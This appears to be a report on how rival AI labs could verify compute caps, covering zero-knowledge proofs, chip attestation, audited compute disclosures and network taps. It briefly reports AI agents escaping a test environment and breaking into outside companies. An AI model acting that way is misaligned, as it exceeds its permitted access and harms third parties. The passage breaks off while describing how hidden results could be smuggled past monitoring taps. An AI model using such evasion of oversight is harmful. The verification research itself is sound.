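# Whether zero-knowledge proofs and other verification tools could let AI labs confirm limits on each other's compute clusters

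## What rival AI labs want to confirm, and the tools proposed

To verify a limit on AI compute is to check from outside whether a company or state has kept a promise about how it uses its AI chips. The promise usually limits training. For example, a lab may agree not to use more than a stated amount of computation to train a new model, or not to begin a large training run before a stated date. Engineers measure computation in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to make it. Training takes place on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips, which are also used for inference, or running finished models for users.

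Competing labs may be willing to accept a cap if they can see that the others keep to it. But none wants a rival inspecting its cluster, which holds what the rival would most like to copy: the training data, the methods, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs as caught in a trap in which none can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the same point about states. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever secretly continues while the others pause could inherit the lead.

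This report takes its names for the two parties from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The Prover is the lab, or its government, that claims the lab's cluster has stayed within the limit. The Verifier is the rival lab, auditor or government that wants to know whether the claim is true.

### Why the question became live in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A week later, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately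 pacing automated AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* records that the count soon reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories asked for the means to make a pause hold, rather than for a pause itself. According to Fortune (2026), those means include a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to bind every company at the same time.

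In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading lab give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that labs in democratic countries then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek terms with authoritarian ones. He called the embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said the arrangement would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until the labs publish firm terms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected to a few firms in one country writing the rules for everyone.

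Governments were even less receptive. President Trump refused to slow down, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Yet neither government ruled out all cooperation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation, and the US and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed both. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, before any agreement exists.

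More specific proposals followed in the autumn. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that labs report how they divide their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text and suggested that labs use this measure to inform shared safety standards. Amodei's second essay asked for legislation, preferably tied to what models can do rather than to compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A compute cap is therefore one candidate among several, but the others would also need many of the same verification tools. Lifland argues that nearly any restriction on AI research fails if a lab can do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors.

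The same article in Diario TI reports that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A competitor would like to confirm statements like this. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun to let in, might vouch for the delay, but a competitor who doubts them has only Anthropic's word.

Existing law does not solve this problem. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible source of systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer measures that compute itself and must notify the European Commission when the model passes the threshold. The Commission can ask for documents, but it does not measure the cluster's compute directly.

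### The basic tools

Most proposals start from the hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits. If a lab hashes a year of cluster logs and then changes one digit, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A lab can use a hash to make a commitment, which is a published fingerprint that fixes data the lab may reveal later. Suppose a lab wants to commit to the statement that it used 4,096 chips in March. If it published only the hash of "4096", a rival could quickly find the match by hashing every number up to a million. The lab therefore attaches a long, secret random number before hashing. The rival then learns nothing from the fingerprint, and the lab cannot later claim to have meant 2,048. A commitment stops the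 lab from changing its statement but does not show that the statement was true.

A lab with millions of log entries will not want to open them all to prove one. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in pairs. With eight entries, the lab hashes each one, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To open entry 3, the lab hands over that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The Verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. To open one entry out of about a million, the lab supplies only 20 hashes.

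With a zero-knowledge proof the Prover need not open the data at all. The standard illustration uses two balls and a colour-blind Verifier. The Prover claims that the balls differ in colour. The Verifier hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. Three properties make this a zero-knowledge proof:

- *Completeness*: if the balls do differ, an honest Prover answers correctly every time.
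- *Soundness*: if they are the same colour, a cheating Prover can only guess, and survives 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.
- *Zero knowledge*: the Verifier already knows whether he swapped, so the answers teach him nothing except that the balls differ. He never learns which one is red.

For a computer program, the Prover rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations and proves that secret, committed values satisfy all of them. Practical systems also remove the conversation. The Prover derives the "coin tosses" from a hash of its own earlier messages, which leaves it no useful control over them, and the proof becomes a file that anyone can check. But for AI models, proving has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that the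 research organisation FAR.AI hosted with the Center for AI Safety.

Attestation relies on the chip as well as on mathematics. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When the Verifier sends a new random number, the chip signs a message containing that number and a hash of its loaded software. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Because the number is new, the Verifier can tell that the message is not a replay of an old one. Many such chips also offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields code and data from the machine's owner. Both methods depend on the manufacturer's honesty and on the key staying secret. Participants in the AViD workshop stressed that current versions give limited protection against an owner who attacks the chip physically.

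Re-running is the simplest method. The Prover keeps a record of its work, and the Verifier repeats a random part of it and compares the results. For example, a training run might be divided into 100 segments, with the model's state saved after each. If the Prover has falsified ten segments and the Verifier repeats 20 chosen at random, the Verifier has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one false segment. The results can be compared exactly only if the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give bit-identical results each time. Computations on AI chips often aren't deterministic, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Someone also has to handle the lab's real data to repeat the work.

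### A claim that is public in part

These tools can support semi-confidential claims. For example, a lab might state that the training run behind a model used 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit of 10^25. The lab would make that total public but keep the architecture, data and weights secret, publishing only commitments to them.

A rival that learns the total can work out the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, because training compute is, by a common rule of thumb, about six times that product. The rival can't work out either number alone, since a model with 100 billion weights and 13 trillion tokens takes about the same compute as one with 200 billion weights and 6.5 trillion tokens. A lab that wants to reveal less could prove only that its total is below the limit.

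If such a proof covers only the multiplication, the lab could have committed to two invented numbers. The proof also has to tie the numbers to the actual training. The AViD workshop heard from two groups, at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, that want to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation used in training. Even a perfect proof about one run doesn't show whether the lab carried out another, either secretly on declared machines or on machines nobody else knows about.

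### One government or two

How many of these tools two labs need depends on whom they can both trust. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same government, which can appoint an auditor, compel both to keep records and punish false statements. The auditor can see secrets that each lab keeps from the other. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that inspectors who work on site, question staff and examine hardware could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That seems largely right for labs in one country, where cryptography would mainly reduce how much the inspectors must see. The harder problems are legal and political. Amodei wants the US government to exempt labs from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits, and Gomez opposes such an exemption.

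An American and a Chinese lab have no such common authority. Each must expect the other's government, and perhaps the other's chipmaker, to help with the cheating. Shavit warned that a chipmaker and a Prover could collude to put a secret way to switch off the logging into the firmware, the chip's built-in control software. The account of the AViD workshop concludes that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by such a strong adversary are probably insufficient on their own, and that physical measurements from outside hold up better against some kinds of manipulation. Such measurements are at an early stage. Researchers at the workshop described first attempts to tell kinds of work apart by their power use, but no treaty could rest on those attempts yet. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, may therefore go too far in saying that nobody outside a data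 centre can tell whether it is training a new model or helping users with recipes. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks the point of better tools is to let the data centres turn back on.

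People disagree about whether checks between countries, the harder case, have to come first. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the employees behind the July letter argued that no single company or country can slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this for countries. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely, so a US slowdown would also leave them less to follow. If this is correct, the United States could limit its own labs without China's agreement, and checks that work under one government would be useful on their own.

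### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Much of the field builds on a paper Shavit wrote at Harvard. He assumed that the Prover will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant, and he considered both a government overseeing its own companies and governments overseeing each other. His design has three parts.

The first is on the chip, where firmware briefly freezes it at random moments, copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory to the Prover's own storage, and keeps a hash of that copy for the Verifier. The moments must be random, or the Prover could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

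The second is in the data centre, where the Prover keeps a transcript of every training run: the settings, the data in order, and regular checkpoints of the weights. It gives the Verifier only hashes of these. Later, the Prover supplies the real files on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The two sides re-run selected segments there to check whether the recorded run would have produced the snapshot found on the chip.

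The third part is a directory that records who owns each AI chip from manufacture onwards. Without it, a Prover could train on chips the Verifier does not know about.

The Verifier does not have to inspect every chip, and Shavit worked out how many are enough. Let q be the share of the Prover's chips that hold an incriminating snapshot. To find at least one of them with probability p, the Verifier must sample about

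s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips in each inspection period, if the run lasts one such period. Take a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP, finished in 30 days by a Prover with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed the run occupies about 3,800 of them. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those 3,800 will hold at least one by the end, so q is about 3.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of detection Shavit arrives at 771 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would take some 24,300, because so few chips would bear its traces. The method favours large runs, and its guarantee covers only those that reach at least twice the threshold.

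He assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that they would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the world would need 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged several gaps in his proposal. No one had proved that a re-running protocol could stop a determined Prover from faking a transcript, and researchers had already published attacks on the closest existing method. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. One of his safeguards, committing to the training data before the run begins, is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data as it learns. Because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's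 protections, he wanted inspectors to examine the sampled chips for signs of tampering.

He also briefly considered cryptographic proofs, but called them "nonviable" for checking rules on large training runs because they were very inefficient and did not scale to the most advanced training. At the AViD workshop three years later, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how his group and others had been reducing these limitations for proofs of a model's outputs, which take much less computation to produce than a training run.

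## Writing a compute limit that can be checked

A compute limit could, for example, cap the FLOP of a single training run, cap the number of chips in use, ban a kind of workload, or cap the share of a lab's compute that goes into making models more capable. What a Verifier has to measure depends on the kind of limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify because that mostly means counting machines and hours, while checking the allocation requires knowing what each job was for.

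### A cap on one training run

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, for anyone to work out its training compute in two ways. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens using 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

One way starts from the model. For every token in the training data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about 4 more. With N weights and D tokens, the total is therefore about

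C = 6 × N × D = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other way starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers that Meta used, but the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, roughly what Meta reported, the cluster does 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finishes the run in about 68 days.

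The two formulas require different evidence. To use the first, a Verifier needs the size of the model and of its training data, which most labs now keep secret. The second uses the chips and dates, which are easier to check from outside, and a utilisation figure, which comes from the lab's own logs. A Verifier who distrusts those logs has to assume 100% utilisation, which gives an upper bound of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for 68 days on this cluster. So a rival who knew only the chips and the dates could confirm that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but not that it stayed below 5 × 10^25, although it did. The upper bound also assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a carefully written limit would state how to count 8-bit operations.

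The same cluster, at the same utilisation, could do about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The declared run used less than a fifth of that, and the rest would be enough to train four more models of the same size. A lab that claims to have trained only one therefore also has to account for the cluster's use on the other 297 days.

Verifying a compute cap on a single training run reveals little about the run. Other labs learn at most the product of the number of weights and the number of training tokens, and they learn less if the lab can prove in zero knowledge that it stayed under the cap. However, a lab can comply with such a cap and still build what the cap was meant to prevent.

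The effect of a limit on training compute depends on what counts as training. Labs first pre-train a model to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab rewards the attempts that succeed. Producing these attempts is inference, and it uses much of the compute in this second stage. If a cap covers only pre-training, a lab can shift its effort to reinforcement learning. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that compute thresholds may become less useful as inference drives more of a model's performance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on pre-training but accept that a future agreement might also have to cover inference or post-training.

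A lab could also get around a cap on each run by stopping just below the limit and starting a "new" run from the saved weights. To prevent this, the limit would have to count all the compute used to produce the final weights, across all runs. Distillation is harder to cover with a definition. A lab trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. If the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total, almost any successor to a big model is over the cap before its training starts. Leaving that compute out means the cap excludes much of what made the small model good.

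No definition of a run accounts for better algorithms. If researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the compute, a fixed cap permits models that would once have needed twice the limit. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties of verification. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models could have used more. Still, a cap at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of that year's Claude models. Meta's 16,384 chips, a modest cluster by 2026 standards, could finish a run of that size in about six months.

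Governments could lower the cap every year, though they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. Or they could limit a model's performance instead of its compute. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for pacing. A perplexity limit would account for better algorithms, but a Verifier would have to test the right model on the right text, and counting FLOP doesn't help with that.

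### Counting chips and banning kinds of work

Checking a cap on chips in use reveals the size of a lab's fleet but not anything about its models. The Verifier has to count the chips and convert different types into a common unit, usually the H100. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put a limit of this form into its export rules. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute.

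Even 760 H100s, at 40% utilisation, do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the 10^25 at which the EU's rules on systemic risk begin. A lab that is short of chips can run them for longer, so a chip cap limits the speed of training more than its size. The lab can also link several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also suggest limiting how the chips connect. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but outside links only fast enough for the text of user requests, which is far too slow for efficient training across groups.

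A ban on one kind of workload requires no arithmetic, but the Verifier must be able to tell that kind from others. The simplest such ban is an inference-only rule, which lets a lab run approved models but not train any. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, argues that a FLOP limit on training is probably harder to check than an inference-only rule but would let some training continue. She warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only rules.

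The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the group behind Lifland's proposal, suggests a narrower ban, under which labs could use AI models for AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The group thinks auditors could do this with some practice.

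Bans like these reveal little about a lab's work if the Verifier learns only that no forbidden job ran. But someone must still examine the jobs, whose contents the lab wants to hide. A lab restricted to inference could also comply while weakening the restriction's effect. It could generate training data now and use it when the restriction ends, and its engineers could keep making inference more efficient. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems even for its strictest option, in which labs spend all their compute on outside customers.

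### Accounting for all of a lab's compute

A limit on shares covers everything a lab does with its chips, including the small experiments that a cap on large runs ignores. Lifland thinks those experiments matter a great deal because, if a rule only delays training runs, researchers keep finding better methods and the lab builds up what he calls a "software overhang". Others might steal those methods before a run is approved, and once it is, all of that progress can arrive at once.

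In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project limited compute for capabilities research by setting two minimums for other uses. Labs would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Because safety work often makes models more capable too, the group assumed in its modelling that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used for them directly. It doubted that a regulator could reliably tell the two kinds of research apart, so instead of relying on auditors to do so, it would have labs publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A lab that did capabilities research as part of its safety work would then help its competitors. The safety minimum would start at around 5% and rise if the arrangement worked.

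In November 2026, Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, which are audited reports for checking this kind of limit. A week later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out how the disclosures might operate and added the limit itself, a shift of compute away from capabilities research.

The lab begins by logging every workload in a database. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The training of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would appear as about 27 million chip-hours. The other details depend on the type of work. For a research job, the log lists the owner, the code and the datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer requests, it lists the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the lab later trains on the results. It also includes a transcript, unless the lab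 has agreed not to retain the customer's data. Inference for the lab's own staff gets a similar entry, with a link to any research jobs it launched. Entries for monitoring, where one model checks others for misuse, link to the work being monitored.

Next, the lab converts all its chip-hours to one unit and uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the workloads. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and the inference that supports them. They admit they can't define it precisely. The lab also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

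The lab then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a lab had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, although a reader would still have to recognise it from the description. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish through a channel where false statements are punished. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible.

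Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this job into confirming that the compute the auditor can see is allocated according to the stated shares, and confirming that there is no other compute.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift with a hypothetical lab:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the lab then trains on | 2% | 1% |
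| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows together are the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a slightly stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by one year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

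The percentages may overstate the effect. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the one before, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. If each step takes ten times as much compute, dividing the research budget by 3.3, as in the table, sets the lab back about half a step. The compute allowed under a percentage cap also grows with the fleet. If the lab in the table acquired 3.3 times as many chips, 20% of the new fleet would provide as much research compute as 66% of the old one. A limit meant to hold for several years would need a ceiling in chip-hours as well as a percentage.

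Work could also escape the limit if it is missing from the log or mislabeled. A lab could have work done on another company's machines, for example by buying AI-generated training data, or could train on records of its customers' requests. Dean and Larsen are especially concerned about outside compute and mislabeling, because a lab can drift into either without anyone explicitly lying. They want each disclosure to state that the lab is doing neither.

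They acknowledge that the basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give labs strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even then, though this is only an estimate for a proposed audit. If the 6% is a share of the lab's total compute, a lab that reported spending 20% on capabilities might really be spending 26%, still far below 66%. An error of this size may be tolerable if a lab promises a large cut.

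The shares also reveal to rivals how much of a lab's compute its customers use and how hard it is pushing its research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider such worries manageable for a related type of disclosure, about the science of AI progress and the automation of AI research. They reason that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the industry-wide technical figures already. That reasoning is less convincing for one lab's fortnightly accounts, which its rivals cannot otherwise see. The same group would also ask less of labs most of the time, since the Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls for reallocating compute only after automated research has crossed a threshold for severe risk.

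### Totals or single workloads

Lifland claims that nearly every plan short of switching the chips off needs an account like this. One of his examples is a rule that doesn't mention compute, under which a lab must wait some months before using a new model internally. Auditors would have to confirm that no internal job runs the new model, that work labelled as customer traffic really is customer traffic, and that the lab has no other machines. These checks are most of the work of verifying a compute account. He reports medium confidence in the overall argument.

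In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI), Cankaya assumes a more hostile setting. The Prover and the Verifier are rival states with the best hacking capabilities in the world. He expects that checking only totals, such as the FLOP of a training run or the split between training and inference, will not be enough against covert development. The evidence must identify each workload, and further safeguards are needed against hidden ones.

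Cankaya's reasoning depends partly on the rules he has in mind. One of his examples is a promise to keep models' chains of thought monitorable, meaning that a model works through problems in human-readable text that reflects what it is really doing. Two training runs of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP look identical in a table of totals even if only one produced such a model. This objection is weaker for a plain cap on FLOP, where the remaining worry is that a state could falsify the total.

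How well a limit can be checked depends heavily on who can read the log. Dean and Larsen's log records individual workloads with their code and data, and only the published disclosure reduces them to shares. When both labs answer to the same government, its auditor can read any entry. AI Frontiers describes a similar approach, in which inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. Lifland's case is the stronger one in this setting, because the totals summarise records that someone independent can read, and a false total can lead to a court case.

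Rival governments would receive each other's totals but not the logs behind them. A state that controls the logging software, the staff and the auditor could publish a plausible account every two weeks regardless of what its chips were doing. Cankaya's argument is stronger in this case, but Lifland is still right that someone must count all the compute.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to combine the two. A data centre's operator keeps a register of its chips' work, a Verifier tests parts of it, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. How much of the work must be verified depends on the size of the limit. On the 16,384-chip cluster, at 40% utilisation, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take about half of the cluster's annual capacity, so a fairly rough account could rule it out. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5%, which is less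 than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. On a cluster ten times as large, the same run would take 0.5%.

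## Recording what a cluster does without exposing it

A lab could hide a training run by leaving it out of its log. To notice the gap, a Verifier needs a second record that the lab cannot edit, and the lab will accept one only if its rivals cannot read it. The low-trust system that Cankaya drafted for rival states takes this record from the network cables, since every job has to receive instructions and data and send out its results. The system captures all the traffic and audits random samples of it later.

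A network tap is a device on a cable that copies the traffic passing through it. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has used 60 of them in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, under rules that require evidence for legal audits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap on AI clusters, which is a harder case because a rival lab, unlike a financial regulator, may not read the copied traffic.

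### From the cable to the audit

When a model answers a customer's question, the answer leaves the server as pulses of light in a glass fibre. A passive splitter can send part of that light down a second fibre. In its simplest form, the splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together. It contains no electronics, and either side can check it under a microscope. FoA's *Optical splitter* gives a typical signal loss of 3.6 decibels for a two-way split, which leaves about 44% of the original light on each branch.

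The second fibre leads to the tap, which collects packets (the small units in which networks send data) into groups of an agreed size and hashes the contents of each group. It treats the customer's answer, an engineer's login session and a file transfer the same way. It leaves out the packet headers, which hold addresses and similar details, because labs rarely keep them and the Prover must later be able to reproduce the exact bytes behind each hash. Labs usually decrypt customer traffic at the edge of their network, so a tap behind that point receives readable data. If the internal links are encrypted too, the tap hashes the encrypted data and the Prover stores the keys.

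Only the hashes leave the site. They travel on a separate fibre, and another splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything on it. The Prover has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Each side records for itself when the hashes arrive, because if the tap sent timestamps, their last digits could carry a hidden message.

The Prover keeps the plaintext and a manifest that matches the hashes to pieces of work. A public version of the manifest might label one sequence of hashes as an answer to a customer and the next as a file download.

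Weeks later, the Verifier picks an interval of hashes at random, and the customer's answer falls inside it. The Prover has to supply the matching plaintext to an isolated room of computers in the data centre, which repeat the work and release only a verdict. If the Prover cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge. Because the Prover cannot predict which interval the Verifier will choose, it has to keep a truthful record of them all.

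Short messages are easy to guess from their hashes. Many services send an answer one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary typically has about 200,000 tokens, so a Verifier could try them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for bitcoin mining could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together. Unpredictable details in the messages, such as timestamps, may defeat the attack anyway.

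### Where to put the taps

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) states that the cost of tapping a link depends mostly on how much data it carries and whether it is made of glass fiber or copper.

| Link | What a tap there would capture | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre to the outside world | Prompts, answers, commands from staff, files sent in or out | Under 0.01% |
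| Servers to storage | Datasets, models as they load, saved checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% |
| Servers to each other, by fibre | Samples of the numbers that chips exchange during a job | 0.2–1.5% |
| Chips to each other, by copper | The same, for work that stays inside a rack | No estimate |

The outside link is cheap to tap because text takes up little space. A unit of 256 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 million, might produce 385,000 tokens a second. Even if the service wraps each token in 250 bytes of formatting, the output is less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send out roughly 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya does not know how much other traffic real data centres carry, so he also priced a case with 100 times as much traffic. The parts for that case came to $885,000, about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3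 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1.

However, most of a training run's traffic never crosses the outside link, because the chips spend the run exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, with each other. A tap on that link would record the data going in and perhaps the finished weights coming out. Cankaya and colleagues' device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and they accept that it does not directly prevent the work itself.

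The outside record can still help rule out a secret run indirectly, by confirming that declared customer work kept the chips busy. This works best for a cluster that serves customers around the clock, and much less well for one that the lab says was idle for a third of the year.

The Verifier needs taps on the links between servers to observe training directly. Those links carry too much data to store, so the taps would take random samples. The taps themselves might have to store these samples, because a Prover who tried to regenerate the data could easily get a slightly different result. A tap also misses traffic that stays below its level of the network. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips into a single pod, and Cankaya points out that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap between pods.

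Inside a rack, chips often communicate over copper, and an electrical signal can't be split the way light can. Recording it would require either a tap that reads and resends the signal or a copying function that the maker of the network switch builds in. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Manufacturers are also linking more and more chips with copper, so optical splitters would miss a growing amount of the communication between chips.

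### Equipment that neither side has to trust

If both labs answer to one government, its auditor could probably buy a commercial tap, install it and keep it under seal. Rival governments can't do this because neither would rely on the other's chips. The Prover will worry that a tap supplied by the Verifier leaks secrets, and the Verifier will worry that one supplied by the Prover forges hashes.

Cankaya would therefore keep the tap as simple as possible, with a fixed function and no software for an attacker to reprogram. An FPGA would be suitable because the buyer configures the chip's circuits after manufacture, which makes it hard for anyone at the factory to plant a flaw that fits the final design. The German company Infodas already makes an FPGA network card approved for classified NATO networks.

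Because the tap is simple and does not interpret the traffic, it cuts files at arbitrary points when hashing them, and the Verifier depends on the manifest to know what kind of data it is asking to open. Programmable computers in the audit room do all the complicated analysis. The Verifier can therefore examine old records again with new software, so a cheat would have to anticipate detection methods that nobody has yet thought of.

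The draft also calls for several taps from different supply chains, each computing the same hashes, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the wider principle "watching the watchers". Each side uses processors it trusts and observes the other side's processors through splitters.

The Verifier's processor computes hashes and sends them out as light through a fibre. A faulty or malicious processor could hide a message in the light's timing or colour, so the signal first passes through a device belonging to the Prover, which converts it to electricity and back and releases it on a fixed schedule. This device could alter the hashes, so a splitter behind it returns a copy of its output to the Verifier's processor, which compares the copy with what it sent.

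Some links must carry data in only one direction. For example, when the Verifier sends the audit room a list of hashes to open, nothing confidential should be able to travel back along the same fibre. A data diode enforces this physically, with a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. The Prover can add splitters to check that no light comes back.

### Smuggling results past a tap

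A Prover who has done secret work on a monitored cluster still needs to get the results out, and ordinary traffic can carry hidden messages. For example, a computer picks a port number when it opens a connection, and the choice between ports 5000 and 5001 can encode one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that choice alone would carry about 10 megabytes a day.

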